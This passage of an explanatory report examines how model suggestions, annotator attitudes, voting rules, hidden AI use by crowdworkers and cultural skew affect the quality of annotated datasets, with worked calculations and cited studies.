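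Now a model suggests an answer to every item and is right 70% of the time, again whichever answer is correct. Each annotator copies the suggestion on a random half of the items and judges the other half as before. Their accuracy falls:

accuracy = (0.5 × 0.70) + (0.5 × 0.80) = 0.75

We can calculate agreement by treating items with right and wrong suggestions separately. If the suggestion is right, annotators who copy it are always right and the others are right 80% of the time, for an average of 90%. If the suggestion is wrong, the average is only 40%, because everyone who copies it is wrong.

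agreement when the suggestion is right = (0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.82

agreement when the suggestion is wrong = (0.40 × 0.40) + (0.60 × 0.60) = 0.52

overall agreement = (0.70 × 0.82) + (0.30 × 0.52) = 0.73

Chance agreement is still 50%, so kappa rises to (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. The annotators agree more often because they sometimes copy the same source, including its mistakes. The same calculation gives these results for better and worse models:

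| Suggestions that are right | Annotators' accuracy | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 65% | 67% | 0.34 |
| 70% | 75% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 85% | 79% | 0.58 |

If the model is exactly as accurate as the annotators, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.52 but accuracy stays the same. If the model is no more accurate than a coin toss, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points and agreement hardly changes. Someone who sees only the last two columns cannot tell whether the suggestions helped.

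Copying also makes mistakes harder to find. Both annotators are wrong on 4% of items without suggestions, and on 11.5% with suggestions that are right 70% of the time. Many projects have a third person settle disagreements between two annotators. Even if this person were always right, 11.5% of the labels would still be wrong, because nobody would recheck the items on which the annotators agreed.

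The example also helps explain the rise in F1 scores. The model's true accuracy is 70%, but it appears to be right only 62% of the time when measured against one annotator's blind labels, because some of its apparent errors are really the annotator's. Its apparent accuracy rises to 81% when measured against the assisted labels. Blind labels can therefore make a model look worse than it is, and GPT-4's true performance in the New York experiment may lie between its two scores.

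### When higher agreement may be a good sign

Agreement can rise without people giving up their own opinions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 people to mark where events begin and end in surveillance-style videos and to label each event, including whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person worked on five videos with a model's suggestions and five without. Suggestions reduced the average time per video by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and made annotators more consistent with one another.

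However, the variety of their labels changed only slightly. Gutiérrez and colleagues concluded that the suggestions had mainly helped people mark when events happened. If two people mark the start of an event a few seconds apart, the difference probably reflects how quickly they clicked, and losing it does little harm. But an overall measure of variety can hide changes in individual videos, and the researchers warn that the suggestions may have influenced the labels in ways they did not detect.

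Agreement can also rise because people look at an item again. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate how positive film reviews were, match explanations to answers in mathematics, and answer questions about the order of events. In a second round, the workers saw an earlier answer, their own or another person's, and could keep or change it.

| Task | Alpha, first round | Alpha, second round |
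|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.819 | 0.892 |
| Mathematics | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Order of events | 0.529 | 0.560 |

The answers also improved. Average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% in mathematics and from 38% to 40% on the order of events, and the ratings of film reviews came closer to the reviewers' own. If a project labels items blind and then has people check them again with a model's suggestions, some of the increase in agreement may therefore come from the second look. But the workers saw an earlier answer, so the experiment does not show how much they would have improved by trying again without one.

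Tao and colleagues also had people revise answers from language models. Their changes did at least as much good as harm in nearly all combinations of task and model, even for film reviews, where the models' first answers were better than the average person's. The researchers told people to use their own judgement and not just copy the earlier explanation. These tasks also had answers the researchers could check, and people may resist a bad suggestion more easily on such tasks than when choosing themes for a conversation.

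#### Labels that people miss

Suggestions can also help people notice things they would have missed. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment by Vilém Zouhar and colleagues in which people marked an average of 1.6 translation errors per passage with a model's help and 0.5 without it. Some of the extra marks may have been wrong, but a reader can easily overlook a small error in a long text.

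*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) found many omissions in labels at Duolingo, a language-learning company. Annotators had labelled short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian, so that the company could give each line to a suitable character in its app. A comparison with a later, more careful set of labels showed that the annotators had rarely added a wrong label but had often missed about half of the right ones. For example, the original annotator overlooked that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, which a model detected.

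The true rate of omissions was probably lower. Gao and colleagues chose many sentences on which the model and the original annotators disagreed, and such sentences are more likely to contain mistakes. They had also rewritten the guidelines, so some of the omissions may have been correct under the old ones.

#### Disagreement without a right answer

Agreement is the wrong goal for items that have more than one reasonable label. When two of WANLI's creators relabelled disputed pairs, they agreed only about half the time. For 12% of these pairs, the two creators and the two crowdworkers together had used all three labels.

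In one pair, the premise was the proverb "If you can't handle the heat, get out of the kitchen", and the hypothesis restated it as advice about pressure and difficult situations. The hypothesis follows if the proverb is read figuratively, but not if it is read as being about cooking. Liu and colleagues decided not to pay for a third opinion on such pairs, because it would probably not have shown which label was correct. They kept the pairs, reasoning that a model can still learn from one reasonable label.

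If both crowdworkers had seen "entailment" as a suggestion for this pair, they might both have accepted it. Neither would have made a mistake, but the dataset would no longer show that people read the sentence in different ways. Even defensible suggestions may therefore do harm when a project wants to record a range of opinions, for example on whether a comment is hateful, because that is where losing disagreement matters most.

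### Using a model to judge annotators

Some projects use agreement with a model to find unreliable annotators. For *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos and colleagues had a Gemini model repeat a task that students had done, matching phrases in car adverts to catalogue entries. Agreement between the model and the students was slightly higher (kappa 0.682) than agreement among the students (0.641). The two figures came from different sets of items, so the researchers concluded only that the model was as reliable as an additional student.

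They then compared each of the 44 annotator accounts with the model. They had set a rule in advance to flag an account only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other students. No account met both conditions, because few students had labelled the same items. The researchers still removed two accounts based only on their poor agreement with the model (kappas of 0.03 and 0.23), and replaced the accounts' 30 records with the model's labels.

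This reasoning is partly circular. The researchers trusted the model because it agreed with the students, and then used it to decide which students to trust. Kappa between the model and the students rose from 0.687 to 0.693 after the removal, but removing the labels that differ most from a model's raises agreement with it whether or not those labels are wrong.

The students were probably wrong here. The researchers reviewed all 30 records and found that both accounts had regularly chosen unrelated catalogue entries, such as a power socket and a leather steering wheel for the word "Alarm". The records made up less than 1% of the total. Removing people this way would be riskier if the task were subjective, because a manual review might not settle who was right, or if a project removed many more people.

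The researchers also checked 60 cases where the students' labels differed from those of a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, and traced about a third to mistakes by the students. Checking only disagreements can't find mistakes that people and models share. Shared mistakes were possible here because the students and Gemini chose from the same lists of about 16 catalogue entries, which earlier Gemini models had helped to compile. If the right entry was missing from a list, neither could have chosen it.

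Almaghout and colleagues used agreement with a model more cautiously, as a sign that something might need investigation. Professional annotators marked translation errors in 70 language pairs, in two separate rounds. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the two rounds hardly agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more with one round than with the other, which suggests that one round had a problem. The model was useful as an outside comparison because the annotators had worked independently of it.

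But low agreement with a model can also cast doubt on annotators who are right. In another dataset, annotators scored translations from English into Egyptian Arabic and agreed almost perfectly with each other (alpha above 0.90). The models' scores conflicted with theirs, producing negative alphas. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and the instructions were to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. The annotators followed this rule, while the models gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

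A project that removed annotators for disagreeing with the models would have removed the people who were right. Checking with a second model would not have exposed the mistake, since the models all made it. The annotators' strong agreement was a better sign of who was right, because they had reached it without seeing the same suggestions.

### Ways to reduce the effect

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have people label each item before they see the model's label. Gao and colleagues did this at Duolingo because of Schroeder and Choi's findings. One annotator per language labelled all the sentences, then a senior expert reviewed a random selection and some of those where the model disagreed with the annotator. The expert changed a label only on clear evidence that it was wrong. The project had no comparison group that saw the model's labels first, so it shows that the method is practical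 but not how much anchoring it prevents.

The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues on the usual sequence, in which a system gives its assessment and a person then confirms or changes it. People tended to agree with the system even when it was wrong. This supports asking for the person's judgement first, but it doesn't show what people do when they see the model's label afterwards.

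Showing reviewers the model's label only after they have chosen their own can still bias the data towards the model. If reviewers recheck only the items on which they disagree with the model, the mistakes they share with it stay in the data. When there are only two possible labels, every change they make also replaces their own label with the model's. A project can limit this problem by also rechecking a random sample of the items on which reviewers and the model agree. It should also save the reviewers' original labels, so that it can measure how much they agreed with each other before the model influenced them.

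The main drawback of labelling without suggestions is that it takes longer, which is one reason Langner and colleagues kept the suggestions in their study of Polish texts. They had seen little difference in agreement without them, but the suggestions could still have changed which labels people chose.

Schroeder and colleagues propose showing alternative ideas instead of a single set of suggestions, or adding the model's confidence, but they tested neither. Two conflicting suggestions might encourage reviewers to read the text more carefully, as Yi's reviewers had to when two models read a French directory differently, but Yi did not compare this with showing one suggestion. Conflicting suggestions could also lead reviewers to pick one when both are wrong. Two models often give the same answer, as GPT-4 and Llama did for many themes in the New York conversations, so there may be no conflict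 to show.

Another option is to let people use suggestions for most of the data and have others label a separate test set without seeing them. This keeps the model's suggestions from raising its own test score, though they can still anchor labels in the rest of the data. The effect on the score can be large. In Schroeder's experiment, scoring GPT-4 against the control group's labels lowered its F1 from 0.79 to 0.47.

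The people who label the test set must work without any help from the model. Ventirozos and colleagues trained a small model only on adverts that Gemini had labelled. The small model scored an F1 of 68.4% on other adverts labelled by Gemini, but 55.2% on adverts labelled by students. The two test sets contained different adverts, and some of the students' labels were wrong, so the gap does not measure Gemini's influence precisely. The students had also started from phrases that Gemini models had marked, so even the lower score may be somewhat too high.

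Blind labels also have weaknesses. The New Hampshire article points out that people who grade long texts without help may overlook information, interpret complicated criteria differently, or change their criteria as they go. It recommends that experts decide what information a good answer needs, since that judgement depends most on their knowledge, and that a model then search the texts for it.

A blind test set also needs to be large enough for the rarest label that matters. In the New York control group, "Basing decisions on data" applied to only four of 200 excerpts. If a model makes no false positives, its F1 for that theme is 0.86 when it finds three of the four and 0.67 when it finds two. Measuring performance on such a theme reliably requires either many more blind labels or a sample with extra excerpts likely to contain it. If those extra excerpts come only from the ones the model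 labelled with the theme, they will not include any that it missed.

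## How reviewers' backgrounds and conduct shape the labels

Blind labels aren't influenced by a model's suggestions, but they still depend on who gives them. Annotator bias is a systematic tilt in labels that comes from who the annotators are or how they work. Annotators with different values or experiences may judge the same item differently, however careful they are. Some annotators are careless, and some secretly have a language model do the work. These problems need different remedies. For example, a project that removes everyone who often disagrees with the majority may lose careful people with an uncommon point of view along with the careless ones.

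### Attitudes and ratings of toxic language

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 US crowdworkers to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs and politics. The table shows how their answers correlated with their average ratings of the anti-Black posts.

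| Annotator's attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Holds traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that differences in racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the posts. The participants' race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

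The link with racist beliefs comes partly from overlap between the questionnaire and the posts. The questionnaire measured, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one post claimed that "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with that are unlikely to call it racist. But the bias would arise the same way in a real dataset, where a label may depend on whether the annotator agrees with the post.

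Ratings of other kinds of post followed different patterns. Conservatives and people with traditional values found the swearing more offensive, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.25 respectively. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and conservatives rated those in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Race made no detectable difference in either study, although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate this dialect more harshly than Black annotators.

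With a larger share of conservative annotators, a project would therefore probably mark fewer anti-Black posts as toxic and more posts as toxic because of dialect or swearing. It could not correct for this by treating some annotators as generally stricter than others.

### How much demographic traits explain

Projects can ask about age or gender more easily than about racist beliefs, but age and gender often explain little about how people label text. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive text. One was POPQUORN, in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings to Reddit comments. A 2023 analysis had found that demographic traits influenced these ratings. Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator a personal baseline, to allow for some people being stricter than others. With these baselines, none of the recorded traits, which included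 age, gender, ethnicity and politics, had a clear effect on its own. The same was true of a hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators.

The baseline matters because each person in POPQUORN gave about 50 ratings. If the five oldest annotators happen to be strict, their 250 ratings can make the habits of five people look like an effect of age.

The method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so modest differences between groups may still exist. The effects of some traits also depended on the text. For example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. Maurer and colleagues found that the wording of the texts and the annotators' attitudes strongly influenced the ratings, but the patterns varied considerably between datasets.

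Annotators' traits can explain little of the overall variation in labels and still make a large difference on some items. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of tweets labelled for sexism, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation. Annotators' traits and unexplained differences together accounted for the other 8%. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times the odds for a white annotator.

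These results are compatible. If 1% of white annotators would call a tweet sexist, odds 5.5 times as high mean that about 5% of Black annotators would. If 20% of white annotators would, the figure for Black annotators is 58%. Annotators' traits can therefore strongly affect the labels on disputed tweets while hardly affecting the rest. A few unusual annotators can also produce estimates this large, so the estimates need to be confirmed with other annotators.

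Demographic traits are also a poor guide to what a particular person will think. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested whether fine-tuned language models could predict individuals' ratings of texts. Adding traits improved the predictions only because unusual combinations of traits identified particular annotators. The models did not learn to predict new annotators' ratings from their traits, and examples of a person's own labels were more useful. A project with no annotators from some group therefore can't reliably replace them by asking a model to answer as a member of that group. Balancing a panel by age and gender also does not guarantee a balance of attitudes.

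### How the panel decides the label

The choice of annotators can decide the final label, even if every annotator gives an honest and careful opinion. In a hypothetical example, five people vote on whether an item is offensive, and the majority decides the label. The voters come from groups A and B, which could differ in attitudes, background or both. Four in five members of group A would find the item offensive, but only one in five members of group B would.

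With one member of A and four of B, there are two ways to get a majority for "offensive". The member of A votes for it (80%) and at least two of the four members of B do too (18.1%), or the member of A votes against it (20%) and at least three members of B vote for it (2.7%):

chance of "offensive" = (0.80 × 0.181) + (0.20 × 0.027) = 0.15

| Panel | Average share voting "offensive" | Chance of an "offensive" label |
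|---|---|---|
| 5 from B | 20% | 6% |
| 1 from A, 4 from B | 32% | 15% |
| 2 from A, 3 from B | 44% | 35% |
| 3 from A, 2 from B | 56% | 65% |
| 4 from A, 1 from B | 68% | 85% |
| 5 from A | 80% | 94% |

Majority voting exaggerates the effect of a panel's make-up. Replacing three reviewers from group B with three from group A raises the average share of "offensive" votes from 32% to 68%, but raises the chance that the majority label is "offensive" from 15% to 85%.

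A larger panel with the same mix makes this worse. With 5 members of A and 20 of B, the chance of an "offensive" label falls to about 1.5%. The extra votes make the result more predictable without making the panel more representative of the people the dataset is for.

The effect is much smaller when the groups are more alike, as the findings on demographic traits suggest they often are. If 55% of A and 45% of B found the item offensive, the chance would be 44% with one member of A and four of B, and 56% with four members of A and one of B.

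### Alternatives to majority vote

Few projects report keeping their annotators' disagreements. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 12% of annotation tasks from 2022 to 2025 used majority vote, and only 0.6% kept the disagreement as a distribution of labels. About three quarters described no method for settling disagreements.

A label distribution, or soft label, records the share of annotators who chose each label. If three of five people find a comment offensive, the model learns to predict 60% instead of "yes". Training on such labels costs little more than ordinary training, but collecting them can be expensive. With five annotators, the standard error of the 60% is about 22 percentage points. Fifty annotators would reduce it to about seven, but the same budget would then cover only a tenth as many comments.

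A label distribution also reflects the mix of people on the panel. If the project knows which group each annotator belongs to, it can calculate the share of each label within each group, then weight the groups by their size in the population. This corrects the average over many items, but if only one annotator from a group labels an item, that person's vote stands for the whole group on that item.

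A project can also keep each annotator's label separately. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes several ways to train on such data:

- A separate model for each annotator is the simplest, but each model learns from only one person's labels. With WANLI's 62 reviewers, this would mean 62 models, each trained on fewer than 4,000 pairs on average.
- A single model can predict a list of labels, one for each annotator. Most of the list is blank for any given item, because each annotator labels only some of the data.
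- Annotators can share most of a model but each have their own final layer, known as a prediction head. The model then needs to learn the task only once, though it still needs enough labels from each person to train that person's head.
- A model can learn a vector for each annotator that represents how that person labels. This adds little to the model's size, but a new annotator has no vector until they have labelled some examples.

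Earlier research found that models can perform better when trained to predict each annotator's label rather than the majority label. But a content filter must still either remove a comment or leave it up, so its developers have to choose how to combine the predictions and whose views to count.

The simplest alternative is to pick one annotator's label at random, as Liu and colleagues did when WANLI's two reviewers disagreed. For the panel with one member of A and four of B, this would give "offensive" 32% of the time instead of 15%. Minority opinions then appear in the dataset about as often as panel members hold them, although each item still has only one label.

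None of this is necessary if annotators are applying a rule. Many toxicity datasets give annotators a detailed definition, and a person who ignores it has made a mistake. Majority vote is then a reasonable way to remove mistakes, as long as most annotators understood the rule.

### How often papers report who annotated

Readers can judge the effect of a panel only if they know who was on it, and papers rarely tell them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured how many annotation tasks came with such information:

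| Reported about the annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |

The audit counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, so its figures for education are on the high side. Some projects may also have collected information they did not publish, for example to protect annotators' privacy.

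Reporting was most complete when researchers used people's labels to build a dataset, less complete when they measured people's performance on a task to compare it with a model's, and least complete when they had people rate a model's output. This is a problem for claims that a model matches or beats people, because the result depends on which people the researchers chose and how well they trained them.

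WANLI is better documented than most datasets. All 62 reviewers whose work went into it were in the United States, which could affect the labels even though the task appears to be about logic. The guidelines allowed a little background knowledge, with the example that "I am watching an NFL game" contradicts "I am watching basketball". A reviewer who did not know that the NFL is an American football league might have labelled the pair neutral.

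### Careless and hostile annotators

Projects try to keep out careless annotators by selecting people with a good record and checking their work. WANLI's reviewers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, and an approval rate of 98%. Liu and colleagues still removed some for extremely careless work, paying them but often discarding their labels. The audit of annotation reporting found mention of filtering labels or annotators after collection for only 24% of tasks from 2022 to 2025.

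Some annotators give wrong ratings on purpose. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an interview with a contractor who had rated answers for several AI companies. The contractor either chose at random or picked the worst answer, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

One unreliable reviewer can make a large difference to an individual label. Suppose three people independently answer a yes/no question and each is right 90% of the time. Their majority answer is right on 97% of items. If one of them answers at random, this falls to 90%, and if one always gives the wrong answer, it falls to 81%.

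Projects often look for bad annotators by measuring how often each person agrees with the others. In the panel example, two members of B agree on the offensive item 68% of the time, but a member of A agrees with a member of B only 32% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees with either of them 50% of the time. On items like this one, a filter based on agreement would remove a careful member of A before it removed the random clicker.

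Test items with settled answers are a fairer check of reviewers' diligence, because people with different values should still get them right. But these items do not measure diligence alone, since Beck and colleagues found that people who view AI favourably miss more of its errors.

### Undeclared use of AI

Tests for careless work may not catch annotators who secretly use a language model, because models can often pass them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that Mechanical Turk workers used a model for 33% to 46% of the summaries in one task. They paid workers one dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to distinguish earlier human summaries from ChatGPT's, then applied it to the 46 new ones. It classified 15 as model-written at a high confidence threshold and 21 at a lower one.

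Keystroke records supported the result, since the classifier labelled as human-written all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. But the sample was very small, and summarising is a task a chatbot can do in seconds.

#### Newer estimates

More recent estimates range from about 1% to more than 80%. The best evidence for a low rate comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their records on Prolific, another platform for online research. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the rate did not rise over the period.

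Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, but the published figures imply that they had help with only about 5% of their own submissions on average.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower. All participants used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate, but three quarters also used other AI services that the researchers could not observe. People who rely heavily on AI may also have been less willing to share their chat histories.

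The recruitment platform seems to matter a great deal. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about privacy and drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for their written answers, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They based these suspicions on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm them.

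When researchers asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases of AI use, but the rate had been so low before that this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers.

Rates of language model use also vary between studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly saw answers that evidently came from language models, in up to 45% of submissions. Some contained phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Low average use on a platform therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular dataset is free of such answers.

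#### Contractors who train OpenAI's models

OpenAI uses thousands of contractors to improve its models, and some of them rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. One contractor said people used it "all the time", but the article gives no measured rate.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI models. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

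Some contractors review the work of others, and part of their job is to look for signs of AI use, including repetitive wording, heavy use of long dashes and unusually fast work. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell suspected contractors which signs they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

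*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed model-written answers, 28 mentioned style as a sign and 28 mentioned speed. Six had kept such answers in their data without special treatment.

The guidance for reviewers on OpenAI's projects describes automatic tools for detecting AI-written text as unreliable and prohibits their use. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues found that one such tool, GPTZero, detected only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT. False alarms are a bigger problem when AI use is rare. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are model-written, a tool that detects 60% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 60 model-written submissions and 198 human-written ones. More than three quarters of the flagged submissions will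 therefore be human-written.

Writing style and detection tools don't help identify AI use when the answer is a rating or a choice between labels, as it is in most annotation. About half of the AI-assisted submissions found by Sehgal and colleagues involved such answers, and Prolific's detector covers only written ones. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking warning signs for each worker across many studies, because a few people account for most of the AI use.

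#### What happens to an independent check

If a person secretly asks a model for a label, the label is no longer independent of models, even if the project records it as blind. When the person uses the same model that the project is testing, the test partly compares the model with its own output. Using a different model does less harm, but the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

Reviewers who secretly use a model to produce blind labels can undermine the methods that use those labels to correct a model's results. In the earlier example of toxic posts, blind labels lowered the model's estimate by seven percentage points, from 30% to 23%. If a third of those labels had secretly come from the same model, the measured difference would have been only 4.7 points, and the corrected figure 25.3%. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the corrected figure would have been 23.1%,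 a negligible error.

The project would have no warning of the larger error. Each copied label matches the model's, so the differences between the sample's labels and the model's would vary less. This would usually shrink the standard error and make the wrong estimate look more precise than the correct one.

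## Cultural skew in drafted data and what checking can remove

Cultural skew is the over-representation of some cultures' people, places, customs or values in a dataset, compared with the population it should serve. The drafts largely determine what a dataset is about, although reviewers influence its labels. If a model sets most of its stories in the United States, the finished dataset will mostly be about the United States, whoever checks it.

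Reviewers rarely notice cultural skew because they usually see one draft at a time. A biography of a Turkish novelist who studied at Yale contains no obvious mistake. The skew appears only when someone counts how many people in the dataset went to American universities.

### Default places

Liu and colleagues had a program find the place names in WANLI and in MultiNLI, the dataset that supplied GPT-3's example pairs, and match each place to a country. In WANLI, 79% of the mentions were of places in Europe or North America, compared with 71% in MultiNLI. The United States accounts for the whole increase:

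| Place mentions | MultiNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 46% |
| Europe and the rest of North America | 45% | 33% |
| Rest of the world | 29% | 21% |

GPT-3 seems to have filled in American places when it copied the patterns of MultiNLI's pairs. Some of the difference between WANLI and MultiNLI may come from the seeds, since Liu and colleagues used only part of MultiNLI. WANLI still mentions places in 210 countries, close to MultiNLI's 227, so counting countries would not have revealed the skew.

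The reviewers were all in the United States and were told to make minimal changes, so they had little reason to correct this skew by, for example, moving a story from Wisconsin to Kenya. Liu and colleagues counted only places, because automatically identifying the origin of people's names is difficult and ethically risky. The skew in names, food or customs could be larger or smaller than the skew in places.

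### Setting the balance by sampling

For *SynthBio*, the dataset of fictional biographies, Yuan and colleagues used a program, rather than the model, to assign gender and nationality. Each person had an equal chance of being male, female or non-binary. For each of eight occupations, including scientist and spy, the program picked nationalities from five randomly chosen countries. The model then filled in the person's other details.

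The next table shows which pronouns the biographies mainly used. It compares *SynthBio* with WikiBio, an older dataset of real biographies from Wikipedia.

| Main pronoun | WikiBio | SynthBio drafts | SynthBio after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| She | 12% | 40% | 37% |
| They | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| No main pronoun | 27% | 6% | 2% |

Sampling brought men and women close to equal numbers even before review. It worked less well for non-binary people, because the model often wrote "he" or "she" regardless of the gender it was given. Review reduced this skew. The attribute list stated each person's gender, so reviewers could see which pronoun was right. Discarding drafts may also have contributed. Reviewers still missed some errors, such as "they were well-known for her feminist stance" in a non-binary artist's biography.

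The people in *SynthBio* come from a wider variety of countries than those in WikiBio, but the mix is not even, partly because reviewers discarded some drafts.

Sampling also did not affect attributes the program did not set. Yuan and colleagues found too many Western institutions and awards in the finished biographies. One Korean man served in the US military, and a Georgian athlete represented the United States at the Olympics. Some of this may have come from the prompts. The example biographies the researchers wrote for the model included a Congolese theologian who went to Yale and a Qatari cyclist who studied at Oxford and competed for the United Kingdom.

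The reviewers worked in Hyderabad, India, so choosing reviewers outside the West did not fix the cultural skew. They were told to check that each life was plausible, and it is plausible that a Congolese theologian studied at Yale.

### Translation keeps the original setting

Many projects make data for other languages by translating English examples. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026), in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, point out that a translated example largely keeps the cultural setting of the original. A question about snow or winter sports tests everyday knowledge in Canada but not in Indonesia, however good the translation.

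Changing the country's name in a question does not always remove cultural skew. BLEnD, a widely used test of everyday cultural knowledge, reuses questions that people wrote about one country by translating them and substituting another country's name. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, found that this produced a question in Chinese about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. People wrote the BLEnD questions, so this kind of skew can arise without a language model, though a model can translate far more examples than people can.

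### An experiment in Indonesian and Sundanese

An obvious next step is to have the model replace foreign references as it translates, or write in the local language from the start. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) compared questions produced both ways with questions written by native speakers. The study used mainly GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023, so its error rates are out of date, but few studies have compared the methods so directly.

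The researchers made multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Indonesian, the national language of Indonesia, and Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers but little data for training models. They used three methods:

- **Adaptation from English.** They selected about 2,000 questions from CommonsenseQA that mentioned things, names or places foreign to Indonesia. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote these in Indonesian to suit the country, and Google Translate turned the results into Sundanese.
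- **Direct drafting.** People chose 750 concepts in five categories (food, places, culture, history and activities). GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions about these concepts in each language.
- **Native writing.** Twelve native speakers, six for each language, wrote about 1,500 questions per language on the same 750 concepts.

Putri and colleagues used machine translation for Sundanese because, in a trial where GPT-4 Turbo adapted English questions directly into the language, 90% of the samples contained errors. The model replaced "bald eagle" with the Javan hawk-eagle in Indonesian, but with an invented creature called "eagle flower" in Sundanese.

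#### Error rates

The researchers then checked 158 adapted questions and 300 directly drafted ones in each language. They counted any flaw as an error, including a typo. Their breakdown of the errors also makes it possible to calculate the rates without typos and similar slips:

| Questions without errors | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from English | 75% | 15% |
| Drafted directly | 69% | 51% |
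| Adapted, ignoring typos | 79% | 23% |
| Drafted directly, ignoring typos | 86% | 67% |

Direct drafting was much better than adaptation in Sundanese. In Indonesian it looks slightly worse, but only because of typos, which a reviewer or spelling checker can easily fix.

Direct drafting still had serious problems in Sundanese. About 18% of the questions were clumsy, and 7% were partly or wholly in the wrong language, usually Indonesian. The wrong language also appeared in 32% of the sets of answer options. A native speaker would notice these errors at once, but would have to repair or discard about half of the drafts.

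#### The komodo problem

In the sample of 158, about 96% of the adapted concepts were real and suited Indonesia. But across the whole dataset, far too many of the adapted questions were about the komodo, a giant lizard from a few Indonesian islands. GPT-4 Turbo replaced "beaver" with "komodo", for example.

Putri and colleagues suggest that the model repeated one standard answer because it lacked enough information about Indonesia, or because some English concepts had no direct equivalent. A reviewer checking a single question about komodos would be right to accept it. But replacing American animals with one Indonesian animal makes the dataset less American, but not much more representative of Indonesia.

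#### Vocabulary and difficulty

The native speakers used a wider vocabulary, with 8,596 different words in their questions compared with 6,677 in the questions the model drafted directly. About 65% of the model's words also appeared in the human questions, but only 40% of the human words appeared in the model's. The human set had about a third more questions, which probably explains part of this gap.

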